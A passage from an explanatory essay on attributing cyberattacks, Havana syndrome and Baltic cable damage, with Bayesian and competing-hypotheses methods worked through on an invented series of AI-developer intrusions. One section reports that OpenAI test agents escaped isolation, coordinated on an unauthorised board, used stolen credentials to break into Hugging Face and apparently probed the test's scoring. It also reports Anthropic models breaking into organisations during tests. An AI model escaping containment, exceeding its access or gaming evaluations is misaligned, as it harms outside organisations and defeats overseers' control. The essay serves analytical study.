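| The intruders reached a Google database about US surveillance orders, according to officials quoted by the Washington Post in 2013 | Strong if true, because it could tell a spy service which of its agents the US was watching |

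Stewart had checked too few places to know how rare the routine was. Once it turned up in English-language code, its likelihood ratio fell to nearly 1, meaning it was almost no help in identifying who was responsible.

China denied involvement, and no trial has tested the evidence. The judgement that one operation hit many companies has held up well. A Chinese state role is also very likely, mainly because of what the intruders looked for, but the public evidence does not show whether an agency's own staff or contractors did the work. Later research made the culprit harder to identify. In 2012 the security firm Symantec linked Aurora to a long series of attacks that followed it and used other previously unknown software flaws. Symantec later suspected that one supplier was providing such attack code to several groups.

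### Havana syndrome

In late 2016 a group of US diplomats in Havana reported vertigo, extreme headaches and other symptoms of head trauma. Many people who have reported the condition since then describe a piercing sound that faded when they moved elsewhere. According to CBS News' *What to know about Havana Syndrome*, more than 1,500 US officials have reported it, in dozens of countries and in Washington.

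The government grouped these reports under the name "anomalous health incidents". The name covers a wide range of experiences, and most of the symptoms, such as dizziness, fatigue and migraine, are common. If a government asks 100,000 officials and relatives to report sudden, unexplained symptoms, and 1 per cent of them have such symptoms in a year for ordinary medical reasons, it will receive 1,000 reports even if nobody has been attacked. If a weapon has also injured 20 people, their cases will make up only about 2 per cent of the reports, and investigators may be unable to identify them.

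In 2022 a panel of experts working for the intelligence agencies used a narrower definition, which covered only cases that met four criteria. The person suddenly heard a sound or felt pressure, often on one side of the head; other symptoms followed almost at once; the sound or pressure seemed to come from a particular place or direction; and no known medical or environmental cause explained the case. The panel thought that pulsed electromagnetic energy from an outside source could "plausibly" explain some of these cases, but it did not establish that anyone had used such a source.

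The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2023) examined whether a foreign actor had caused the incidents, deliberately or not. Most agencies judged it "very unlikely" (a probability of 5 to 20 per cent on the US intelligence scale) that a foreign adversary was responsible. They had found no evidence linking an adversary to any case, and officials said that other causes explained the vast majority. According to HSToday's *Intelligence Community Agencies Find It Unlikely That Foreign Adversary Caused ‘Havana Syndrome’*, medical opinion had also moved away from an attack as the explanation. According to *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’* (Lillis, 2026), William Burns, then director of the CIA, had expected the investigation to find Russia responsible but gradually changed his mind.

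The medical studies became less alarming as their designs improved:

| Study | Who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, 2018 | 21 people from Havana, no comparison group | Problems with balance, eye movements and thinking, similar to concussion |
| University of Pennsylvania, 2019 | Brain scans of 40 patients and 48 healthy people | Differences in the volume and structure of brain tissue, of uncertain medical importance |
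| National Institutes of Health (NIH), 2024 | Brain scans of 81 patients and 48 healthy people | No significant differences |
| NIH, 2024 | Clinical tests of 86 patients and 30 people in similar jobs | Few differences, but more fatigue, depression, post-traumatic stress and trouble with balance |

The 2018 study could not show how many healthy diplomats would have done badly on the same tests. The 2024 studies could, but they are much stronger evidence against widespread brain injury than against a few real attacks. Suppose 4 of the 86 patients had a real injury that lowered their score on some test by one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much scores vary. The average for all 86 would then fall by 4/86, or about 0.05 standard deviations. With groups of 86 and 30, the difference between the averages typically varies by about 0.21 standard deviations by chance, so nobody would notice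 the drop. The NIH researchers also examined patients with more typical cases separately, which helps, but that subgroup was smaller and could still have included cases with different causes.

Doctors also examined some patients long after their symptoms began, so an injury might have healed by then. The NIH ended its research in 2024 after an internal inquiry found that some patients had felt pressured to take part. This was a serious ethical failure, but it does not by itself make the scan results wrong.

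The National Intelligence Council's next assessment, *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025), kept the main judgement, but two agencies dissented. One saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon or prototype to harm a small number of the people who reported incidents. The other saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in the reported cases. Both had low confidence. The change was more limited than headlines such as the Washington Examiner's *Two US agencies break with rest of intelligence community on Havana syndrome* may suggest. Neither agency had concluded that a state was behind the whole series, and an agency could think an attack on a few people was quite possible while agreeing that almost all reports had other causes.

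The two agencies changed their judgements at about the time the US government learned of two devices. Strobel and Nakashima's *CIA, Pentagon investigated secret ‘Havana syndrome’ device in Norway* reports that a Norwegian government scientist built a machine that emits microwave pulses and tested it on himself in 2024, hoping to prove it harmless. He developed neurological symptoms, though one person familiar with the test said they differed from those of a classic case. The US government also secretly bought a portable device that emits pulsed radio waves and contains some Russian parts. The devices make a weapon more plausible, but they don't link one to any of the 1,500 reports.

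Critics of the assessments argued that the agencies had found no evidence because they had not looked properly. Crawford (2024), the Republican chairman of a House intelligence subcommittee, wrote in *Investigating the Intelligence Community’s Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* that the 2023 assessment lacked "analytic integrity". The first person to report an incident in Havana told the Miami Herald, "You can’t find anything if you’re not looking for it". An intelligence official denied that the analysts had held back, and told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that many of the victims were their friends and colleagues.

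This dispute matters because finding no evidence means more when the search was thorough. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a foreign state attacked US officials. If the agencies would have had a 90 per cent chance of finding evidence of such a campaign, their failure to find any lowers the probability to 9 per cent. If they would have had only a 30 per cent chance, the probability falls only to 41 per cent. Outsiders can't tell whether the agencies' chance was closer to 90 or 30 per cent, because the collection effort is secret.

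In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, withdrew both assessments. Her office said in a memo that the assessments had excluded relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, and that the agencies had limited their collection to protect their conclusion. If this is right, the earlier judgement of "very unlikely" deserves less trust. But withdrawing a judgement does not establish the opposite one, and Lillis reports that it was unclear whether a new investigation would follow. Gabbard and her allies in Congress had long pressed the issue, so they were not neutral reviewers.

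The US government has continued to act as if a weapon may have caused Havana syndrome. *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), an opinion article by Michael Aaron Cody, reports that the Pentagon announced in July that it had paid nearly $3 million to affected personnel and renamed its investigating team after "directed energy". *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reported the same month that Anomaly 6, a phone-tracking firm, had joined a government task force on the syndrome. Location data could supply evidence that investigators have lacked, such as a single foreign phone that was near several victims when their incidents occurred.

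Matches between suspects' travel and reported incidents also need to be compared with the number expected by chance. *Ten Years After Havana* (Suarez, 2026), an advocacy newsletter, relays the case made in a new book by two producers of the television programme *60 Minutes*. The book points to the travels of officers from Unit 29155 of Russian military intelligence. Suppose each city these officers visit produces a report of Havana syndrome in one week out of ten. If an officer made 40 week-long trips, about four would coincide with a report by chance. The travel records become strong evidence only if the matches greatly exceed that number, or if the officers were near particular victims' homes.

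As of December 2026, the cause of the illnesses is still in dispute, and no public evidence ties a state to any individual case. In October, Butler (2026) claimed in *Havana Syndrome hits the homefront* that Walter Reed, a military hospital near Washington, was treating at least six new cases. Even if that is correct, six more people with unexplained symptoms would add little to the evidence from the 1,500 earlier cases.

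### Damaged cables in the Baltic Sea

A broken undersea cable stops working at a known time, ships broadcast their positions, and a dragged anchor leaves a mark on the seabed. Investigators could therefore quickly tie most of the damage to particular ships, without relying on anyone's account of what they felt. They could not tell from the cable whether the crew had meant to break it.

| Ship | Date | Damage | Findings |
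|---|---|---|---|
| Newnew Polar Bear | October 2023 | A gas pipeline and telecommunications cables | A Chinese inquiry blamed a storm; Hong Kong prosecutors charged the captain in 2025 |
| Yi Peng 3 | November 2024 | Two telecommunications cables | Swedish accident investigators could not determine whether it was deliberate |
| Eagle S | December 2024 | One power cable and four telecommunications cables | A Finnish appeals court sent the case back for trial |
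| Vezhen | January 2025 | One telecommunications cable | Swedish prosecutors found that it was not sabotage |
| Fitburg | December 2025 | Two telecommunications cables | A Finnish court convicted two crew members of intentional damage |

Several politicians inferred sabotage from repeated cable cuts in the Baltic Sea. After two cables were cut within about a day of each other in November 2024, the German and Polish foreign ministers pointed to a pattern of Russian hostility, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Europe nations investigate cut cables in the Baltic Sea*. But one ship is suspected of making both cuts, so they may not have been independent events. A month later the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the incidents "part of a pattern of deliberate and coordinated actions", the Associated Press (2024) reported. Russia has called such accusations groundless.

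Intelligence officials were more sceptical. A Washington Post story carried by The Spokesman-Review reported that the United States and half a dozen European security services had found no sign that the ships had dragged their anchors intentionally or on Moscow's orders. Intercepted communications and other evidence pointed to inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships. Data Center Dynamics reported that one European official said there was evidence to the contrary, but officials declined to elaborate. The Record reported that a Norwegian official said Russia would probably not endanger its own smuggled oil exports. That argument fits a tanker like the Eagle S better than a general cargo ship like the Fitburg.

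The sceptics also compared the series with the normal rate of damage. According to The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage*, officials had heard in briefings that cable faults had not risen faster than shipping traffic. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, attributes about 30 per cent of cable damage incidents worldwide to dragged anchors.

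The officials did not publish their Baltic figures, and the conclusion depends heavily on them. The industry usually estimates 150 to 200 cable faults a year worldwide, of which dragged anchors cause roughly 50. If 5 per cent of those normally happened in the Baltic, there would be about six on average in the 27 months from October 2023 to December 2025, and the chance of five or more would be about 70 per cent. If the Baltic's normal share were 1 per cent, there would be about one on average, and the chance of five or more would be less than 1 per cent. These calculations are slightly biased against accident as the explanation, because the period begins and ends with an incident. Incidents also have to be counted by ship rather than by cable, because the Eagle S alone damaged five cables.

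A long anchor drag is only moderate evidence of intent. Critics of the accident theory doubted that a crew could drag an anchor so far without noticing, and a German navy captain argued that the anchor and chain of a ship like the Eagle S weigh more than 100 tonnes and make a lot of noise. But the International Cable Protection Committee notes that crews on large ships may not notice at first, and it cites a ship that dragged its anchor for about 180 miles in 2008 and damaged six cables.

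#### The Eagle S

On 25 December 2024 Finnish authorities noticed that a power cable had failed and contacted the tanker Eagle S. The crew told them that both anchors were up and secure. According to *Finland appeals court revives case against Eagle S Officers over cable breaks* (Martin, 2026), the ship then dragged its port anchor for another 90 kilometres and more than three hours, cutting four more cables, until armed officers boarded it from helicopters.

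Prosecutors argued that the tanker's officers should have known the anchor was down. According to The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Anchor Dragging Case Reopened by Helsinki Appeals Court*, the officers blamed the ship's loss of speed on an engine problem and pointed to the bad weather. In October 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed the case because it could not apply Finnish criminal law to events outside Finnish waters.

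Reuters' *Finnish Court Dismisses Case Against Eagle S Crew* (2025) inaccurately stated that prosecutors had failed to prove intent. According to the Helsinki District Court's notice, *District Court judgment in the criminal case involving the tanker EAGLE S* (2025), the charge was that the officers had known about the poor condition of the anchor equipment, and nobody had alleged that they damaged the cables intentionally. Recording the dismissal as a finding of "accident" would be wrong, because the court did not decide what happened.

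On 27 August 2026 the Helsinki Court of Appeal ruled that Finland could try the officers after all. It accepted that the anchor might have fallen by accident, but not that the dragging was still accidental after the coast guard's call. The parties had until 26 October to seek leave to appeal to the Supreme Court. The three officers have left Finland, so even if a trial takes place, it may reveal little more.

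#### The Fitburg

The cargo ship Fitburg left St Petersburg on 30 December 2025 and dragged its anchor chain, with the anchor's broken-off shaft still attached, for about 130 kilometres. It crossed nine cables and a gas pipeline. On 5 November 2026 the Helsinki District Court found that the captain and the bosun, who was responsible for the anchor, had acted intentionally.

Demokraatti's *Fitburg-laivan kapteenille ja pursimiehelle ehdotonta vankeutta* (2026) reports that the Fitburg's anchor had been up when the ship left port and that its locking mechanism worked, which made an accidental drop much less likely. The mark on the seabed ran back to the edge of Russian waters, so someone had lowered the anchor before the ship left those waters. The ship kept dragging it for about two hours after Finnish authorities first made contact.

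The captain received three and a half years in prison and the bosun two years and ten months. Both deny wrongdoing, and the captain plans to appeal, according to Reuters' *Finnish Court Jails Cargo Ship Captain, Crew Member* (2026).

The verdict is the best public evidence so far that someone damaged Baltic cables on purpose, but it is much weaker evidence of a Russian state operation. Prosecutors did not claim that the captain ordered the anchor lowered or that the bosun helped lower it, and the court's reported findings do not identify anyone ashore who gave them instructions. The anchor's drag mark leads towards Russia because the ship came from there, which does not show that the Russian state was involved.

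The verdict also leaves the earlier cases open, since some crews may have cut the Baltic cables deliberately and others by accident. It should raise the estimated probability that the Eagle S crew acted deliberately, because a similar crew apparently did so a year later. But the Eagle S allegedly had defective anchor equipment, whereas the Fitburg's lock worked, and the finding on the Vezhen still stands. The intelligence officials who favoured accident as the explanation in early 2025 could have been right about the ships they had examined, even though the court later found that another crew had acted intentionally.

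### What settled these cases and what did not

| | Operation Aurora | Havana syndrome | Baltic cables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the series | Google and 20 to 33 other companies | More than 1,500 people | Five ships |
| How investigators learned of cases | Google found most of them on the attackers' server | People reported their own symptoms | Operators noticed faults at once |
| What counted as a case | An intrusion with the same malware or servers | A wide range of unexplained symptoms | A damaged cable or pipeline and a ship that had crossed it |
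| Main alternative | Unrelated hackers | Ordinary illness, stress | Bad seamanship, faulty equipment |
| Evidence shared between cases | Malware, an unknown software flaw, a server | None made public | None made public that points to common orders |
| Normal rate | Hardly needed, because the shared traces were rare | Unknown | Roughly known worldwide, unpublished for the Baltic |
| State involvement, on public evidence | Very likely | Disputed | Unproven |

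Havana syndrome has by far the most reports of any of these series, and it is the least understood. After ten years of reports, investigators had no trace linking any two victims and no good estimate of how many officials would have fallen ill anyway. Aurora's investigators could reach a conclusion from only a few dozen companies because those companies had something rare in common. In the Baltic, the court learned more about the Fitburg from the anchor lock and the mark on the seabed than it could from the four earlier ships.

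A narrow definition can exclude real victims, though. If Google had counted only companies with exactly the same malware, it would have missed any victim for which the attackers had changed their tools. The 2022 panel's description of Havana syndrome would exclude someone injured by a weapon who never heard a sound or felt pressure. Investigators can reduce this problem by using the narrow definition to test for a common cause and keeping the doubtful cases on a separate list, as Google did with the activists' accounts.

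The invented series contains both kinds of evidence. Incidents 1 and 2 resemble Aurora, because the same certificate signed the loader at two developers. Incident 7, in which fake recruiters approached Developer D's staff, could easily develop as Havana syndrome did. If an industry body asked every AI developer to report suspicious recruiters, it might receive thousands of reports, because real recruiters approach AI engineers constantly and some are pushy or vague about their clients. It would learn more by asking only for reports of recruiters whose claimed employers denied knowing them, and by checking how often engineers at ordinary software companies receive similar messages.

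## Weighing rival explanations, including deception

In incident 5 of the invented series, someone used a contractor's valid account to read the storage that holds Developer B's weights, and no ransom demand followed. The intruder could have been a foreign intelligence service, a criminal gang, a commercial rival, the contractor acting alone, or another company's AI agent. Most of the evidence that fits one of these suspects also fits the other four, so an analyst who begins with any one of them will find plenty that fits.

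### Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, proposed a method for avoiding this mistake. He was a CIA veteran, and British and American intelligence agencies now teach his method, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), to their staff. The book's chapter on it, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, sets out eight steps:

1. List all the reasonable explanations, with help from colleagues who see the problem differently.
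2. List the evidence for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one piece of evidence at a time and mark how well it fits each explanation.
4. Reword, add or merge explanations where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Go down each column and try to rule the explanation out. The one with the least evidence against it is provisionally the most likely.
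6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items that might be wrong or planted.
7. Report how likely every explanation is, including the ones you reject.
8. Write down what future observations would change your mind.

People usually take one explanation at a time and collect the evidence for it, so step 3 feels the least natural. For incident 5 the table might look like this, if state contractors count with the state service and hobbyists with the criminals:

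| Evidence | State service | Criminals | Rival | Lone insider | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intruder used a valid account | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The intruder read the weight storage | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| No ransom demand followed | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The use of a valid account doesn't help the analyst choose between the explanations, because a state service can steal a password, a criminal can buy one, and an insider already has one. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. An analyst who wanted to blame a state could list a lot of evidence like this, but it would support the other four explanations equally well.

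To compare explanations, the analyst multiplies the probability of each by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true. If the valid account has a probability of 0.4 under all five explanations, the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1. Multiplying by 0.4 shrinks all five probabilities by the same factor, so each explanation keeps its share of the total.

However, evidence can fit every explanation without being equally probable under all of them. Some gangs sell what they steal without contacting the victim, so the lack of a ransom demand doesn't contradict the criminal explanation, but it is much less probable if criminals were responsible. An analyst who marked it as fitting every explanation and deleted it in step 4 would lose one of the few useful items in the table.

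Step 5 causes a bigger problem for attribution. The criminals have two marks against them and the other four suspects have none, so the method ranks those four equally, with an AI agent as likely as a state service. Counting only the evidence against each explanation also favours suspects who could have done almost anything. A state service may be skilled or clumsy, patient or hurried, and may want weights, emails or money, so hardly any trace counts against it. Using probabilities corrects for this, because a state service that might do a hundred different things can't be very likely to do any particular one, and the analyst has to enter that lower probability.

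### Tests on analysts

*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the method (ACH) on 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation, with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, learned ACH in a half-day session. All 50 then tried to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They had 12 facts about him, such as which languages he spoke, and figures for how common each was in each tribe. They also knew that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population.

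Given all this information, the right answer was the third tribe, with a probability of 46 per cent. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose it, as did 8 of the 24 untrained analysts who answered. Guessing would have produced about six correct answers in each group.

The trained analysts probably lost some accuracy by ignoring the sizes of the tribes. Only 3 of the 25 used them, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained analysts. ACH has no step for this kind of information. Investigators of a break-in would make the same mistake if they ignored how often criminals, insiders and states break into companies. Only five of the trained analysts followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each explanation, and 20 of the 25 ended up with at least one tie in their rankings.

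The training had some good effects. Fifteen of the trained analysts checked how much their conclusion depended on particular assumptions, but only one untrained analyst did. The trained group was also better at recognising which facts were useful, although this did not make its answers more accurate.

After the task, the 50 analysts gave a probability for each tribe. Each analyst's four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but the totals averaged 177 per cent in the trained group and 154 per cent in the other. Adjusting the figures to add up to 100 per cent reduced the average error by about a third. Nobody can make that correction if analysts write only "likely" or "possible".

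This experiment had too few people to show that the training is useless. Its results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 24 percentage points in correct answers to a gain of about 29. The analysts also received all four explanations, so the experiment couldn't test whether ACH helps people think of ones they would otherwise miss. And they were told that the man had taken a truth serum, which ruled out deception. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. That seems right for the scoring in steps 3 to 5, but it is less convincing for step 1, because thinking of the right explanation is often the hard part of a real case.

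Another British experiment included possible deception. It used the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to the intelligence agencies, and a scenario adapted from the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. The method did not significantly reduce the number of people who favoured evidence for their existing view, or who gave too much weight to what they read first or last. When participants judged whether information was credible, the possibility of dishonesty influenced them more than anything else. These groups were also small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

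Karvetski and Mandel had more participants, 227, and gave them evidence from sources of varying reliability. Participants assigned probabilities to two explanations in each of six cases. Those who used ACH gave probabilities that were no more consistent with one another than those of participants who didn't use it.

These results are a fairly good reason to stop using ACH's scoring rule. Listing the explanations and searching for missing evidence are still worthwhile, because they take little effort and leave a record that colleagues can challenge. To replace the scoring rule, Dhami and colleagues suggest Bayesian reasoning, in which the analyst starts with a probability for each explanation and updates it as evidence arrives. They concede that this can be complex and may require software.

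The change is smaller than it sounds, because *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* already suggests that analysts could replace the marks in the table with the probability of seeing each item of evidence if a given explanation were true. But the procedure lacks a step for estimating how probable each explanation was before considering the evidence.

### Incident 5 with explicit probabilities

An explanation's prior is its probability before the analyst considers the evidence in the case. In the table below, two analysts agree about the evidence, which is that a contractor's valid account read the weight storage and no ransom demand followed. They disagree only about how often states and criminals attack AI developers. All the priors and evidence probabilities are invented.

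| Explanation | Probability of the evidence if true | First analyst's prior | First analyst's result | Second analyst's prior | Second analyst's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State service | 0.30 | 0.15 | 47% | 0.05 | 22% |
| Criminals | 0.02 | 0.45 | 9% | 0.55 | 16% |
| Commercial rival | 0.15 | 0.10 | 16% | 0.10 | 22% |
| Lone insider | 0.10 | 0.25 | 26% | 0.25 | 36% |
| AI agent | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.05 | 4% |

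For the first analyst, the state service's product is 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, which is about 47 per cent of the five products' total of 0.0965. The evidence has roughly tripled the probability that a state service was responsible. The state service is now the leading suspect, but it is still slightly more likely that someone else did it.

The second analyst's leading suspect is the insider. On the US intelligence scale, the first analyst would report a "roughly even chance" that a state service was responsible, and the second would call it "unlikely". Studying the logs further wouldn't settle the matter, because they already agree about the logs. If neither states a prior, each may think the other has misread the evidence, and a reader who sees only one report won't know that its conclusion depends on an assumption about how common state attacks are.

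If the insider's prior stays at 25 per cent, the state service is the leading suspect whenever its own prior is above about 8 per cent. Incident lists are so incomplete and skewed that hardly anyone could say with confidence whether the true figure is above that. It is therefore better to calculate the result for a range of priors. If the same suspect leads throughout the range, disagreement about the priors doesn't matter much. In this case it matters a great deal, because the leading suspect changes within the range.

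The probabilities of the evidence need the same treatment. The figure of 0.02 for criminals is based on the assumption that a gang with access to the weights would nearly always demand money. If more gangs quietly sell access or data, and the right figure is 0.10, the first analyst's probability for a state service falls to 34 per cent, equal to that for criminals. The absence of a demand is also stronger evidence against a gang after six months than after a week, because a gang may take a month to prepare its demands.

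More evidence can bring the two analysts closer together. A contractor acting alone would have had little reason for incident 6, the blocked attempt on Developer A through the same staffing firm. Suppose the attempt has a probability of 0.30 if either a state service or criminals were behind incident 5, 0.20 if a rival was, 0.10 if an AI agent was and 0.02 if a lone insider was. With each analyst's earlier results as priors, the probability of a state service rises to 68 per cent for the first analyst and 39 per cent for the second, while that of a lone insider falls below 5 per cent for both. Both analysts now consider a state service the most likely culprit, though they still disagree about how likely it is.

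### Olympic Destroyer and forged evidence

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware wiped data from the Games' computers and disrupted the Wi-Fi and the official website. Some spectators could not print their tickets. Security researchers named the malware Olympic Destroyer.

Several traces pointed to Lazarus, the North Korean group. The malware wiped files in a similar way to an earlier Lazarus program, and one of its file names resembled one that Lazarus had used. The most persuasive trace was in the "Rich header", a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program to record which versions of the tools built it. The Russian security firm Kaspersky found that the wiping component's header exactly matched that of a Lazarus program, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Other researchers saw similarities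 to code from Chinese and Russian groups.

Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the program. According to the header, the attackers had used Microsoft tools from the late 1990s, but the program contained a feature that only later tools could have produced. Someone had copied the header from the Lazarus program into the new one.

US officials had already told the Washington Post that Russian military intelligence carried out the attack and tried to make it look North Korean. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks. Russia denies involvement, and no court has tried the officers.

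The possibility of forgery limits how much any trace can prove, however rare the trace is. Suppose the header would match in half of all Lazarus attacks and in one in 10,000 attacks by other groups. The likelihood ratio is then 5,000. If one in 50 other attackers would deliberately copy a Lazarus header, the ratio falls to about 0.5/0.02, or 25. Eliminating chance matches would not raise the ratio above 25, because nearly all the matches from other groups would be forgeries. Once researchers know that the header is forged, it is evidence against North Korean responsibility, since Lazarus had little reason to paste an old header from one of its own programs into a new one.

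Analysts therefore need to ask how hard each item would be to forge, and *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests adding a scale for this to the table. A header, a file name or a comment in Korean takes a few minutes to fake. Copying code is harder because the forger has to obtain a sample and get it working, but security companies and researchers hold thousands of samples. Using another group's server requires breaking into it or buying access. A group's history is the hardest thing to forge, because someone imitating its choice of victims over several years would have to run the attacks.

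Attackers' past activity can also reveal that they planted false evidence. A researcher at the security firm FireEye linked infected documents used to prepare the Olympic attack to servers from earlier Russian operations. The attackers had set up those servers for other purposes, before they needed to implicate North Korea.

The motive was harder to disguise than the malware, because the attackers couldn't paste a false one into a file. Russia was angry because the International Olympic Committee had barred its athletes from competing under their own flag after a doping scandal. North Korea had less apparent reason to attack, since it had sent athletes to the Games and Kim Jong Un's sister was at the ceremony. By itself this is only moderate evidence, because governments sometimes act against their apparent interests.

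The contractor's involvement is the easiest part of incident 5 to fake. Anyone else who uses the contractor's password creates false evidence against the contractor, even unintentionally, so B should give the name on the account less weight than the door and laptop records.

An analyst can't rule out deception just because they found no sign of it. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after US intelligence agencies had reported no indication that it would do so soon. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* uses this case to distinguish an explanation that evidence has disproved from one that merely lacks evidence. If India was hiding its preparations, the agencies should not have expected to see them. A competent false flag may also leave no visible signs. Kaspersky would have had nothing to find if the forger had also matched the header to the code.

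The opposite mistake is to dismiss every inconvenient trace as planted. Analysts should also assign deception a prior probability. Most attackers probably don't plant evidence, because it takes work and may leave new traces. An analyst who suspects a false flag should be able to say which trace was forged, how the forger would have done it, and what they would gain.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

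On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had got into part of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an autonomous system of AI agents that got in through the company's processing of uploaded datasets, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The agents accessed a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets.

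The first attempt to analyse the attack failed because commercial AI models refused to process the malicious commands in the logs. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines. Investigators used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and to separate real damage from decoy activity. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reports this change of model.

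Hugging Face did not name a culprit. The agents appeared to run on a framework built for security research, and the company did not know which model they used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open model without restrictions. In either case, most readers would probably have assumed that a person was directing the agents.

An analyst using this announcement could have made a reasonable case that a state was responsible. The intruder had taken credentials and internal data, worked over a weekend, created decoys and, as far as the announcement said, demanded no money. AI agents attacked Taiwan's government in the same month, which might have suggested a wider campaign. All of this also fits a criminal group that planned to sell the credentials. If the analyst had listed only human culprits in step 1 of Heuer's method, the other seven steps could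 not have led to the right answer.

On 20 July, four days after the announcement, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that an OpenAI model escaped its closed environment during a cybersecurity test. The model then used a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the attack.

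Hugging Face's logs recorded what the intruder did on its machines, but OpenAI had access to the agents' side of the events, which Hugging Face could not see. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI and the AI safety group Redwood Research published their own reports the same day.

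The agents' motive would have been almost impossible to infer from Hugging Face's logs, because the agents took credentials to gain further access, just as a spy or a thief would. Their teamwork would also have been misleading, because hundreds of agents sharing information and pursuing a common aim look like an organisation with a plan, which until recently would have been made up of people.

OpenAI's admission damaged the company, so it is more credible than an accusation from a rival would be. The claim that no human directed the attack needs more checking, because OpenAI would rather admit to losing control of a test than to an employee ordering a break-in. METR and Redwood did some of that checking, though they presumably had to rely on OpenAI's records.

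AI developers' own models have also broken into organisations other than Hugging Face. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Anyone who investigated the earliest of these break-ins before July would have had little reason to suspect a test at an AI company.

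An analyst who gives the escaped-agent explanation a prior probability of zero can never reach it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Suppose instead that the prior is 5 per cent, and the traces in Hugging Face's announcement are 20 times as probable if an escaped agent was responsible as they are if one of the other suspects was. The odds then rise from 5:95 to 100:95, a probability of about 51 per cent. With a prior of 0.5 per cent, the same evidence raises the probability to only about 9 per cent.

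An analyst can choose such a prior with the rule of succession, which adds one imaginary case of each kind to the record. If another company's agent carried out one of 40 solved intrusions at AI companies, the rule gives (1 + 1)/(40 + 2), or about 5 per cent. With no such case among the 40, it would still give about 2 per cent. The same reasoning supports keeping a small probability for explanations that nobody has thought of yet. Before July, most analysts would not have thought of escaped agents.

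This explanation is also unusually easy to test. Developer B can ask the main AI companies whether any of their agents were running security tests when the contractor's account read the weights. A "no" should lower the probability that an AI agent was responsible, but only to the extent that the company would have noticed an agent escaping. OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already published its account.

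## From a named actor to a responsible state

Suppose investigators trace incident 5 of the invented series, in which an intruder read Developer B's weight storage, to a private company that also works for its country's intelligence service. The government may have ordered the theft, bought the stolen data afterwards, ignored the theft or known nothing about it. B's logs could look the same in all four cases, so the investigators also need evidence about what the government did.

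### Ten degrees of state responsibility

Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, criticised analysts who won't assess which country was behind an attack until technical forensics is complete. He proposed asking how far a government is responsible, and set out ten possible answers:

| Degree | What the government does | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop the attack | Arrests, seized servers, quick replies to the victim's country |
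| State-prohibited but inadequate | Tries to stop it and fails | The same efforts, but the attack continues, and domestic victims fare no better |
| State-ignored | Knows and does nothing | It received a detailed warning and left these attackers alone, though it pursues others |
| State-encouraged | Urges private attackers on as a matter of policy | Public praise, prizes or jobs for attackers |
| State-shaped | Gives them some support | Payments, tools, training, protection from the police |
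| State-coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details | Messages between officials and attackers before the attack |
| State-ordered | Directs private attackers to act for it | A contract or instruction for this operation, and delivery of the results |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own staff, who attack | Operators on the state's payroll whose superiors had not approved |
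| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces | Operators on the payroll with orders from their superiors |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private attackers together | Officers and contractors who share servers and divide the work |

The victim's side can sometimes create evidence that distinguishes the lowest degrees of state responsibility. If B's government gives the other government the addresses of the thief's servers, and they are still running six months later, the other government can no longer claim ignorance. It may still be unable to act, and one way to check is to see whether its police shut down similar servers within days when the victim was a domestic bank.

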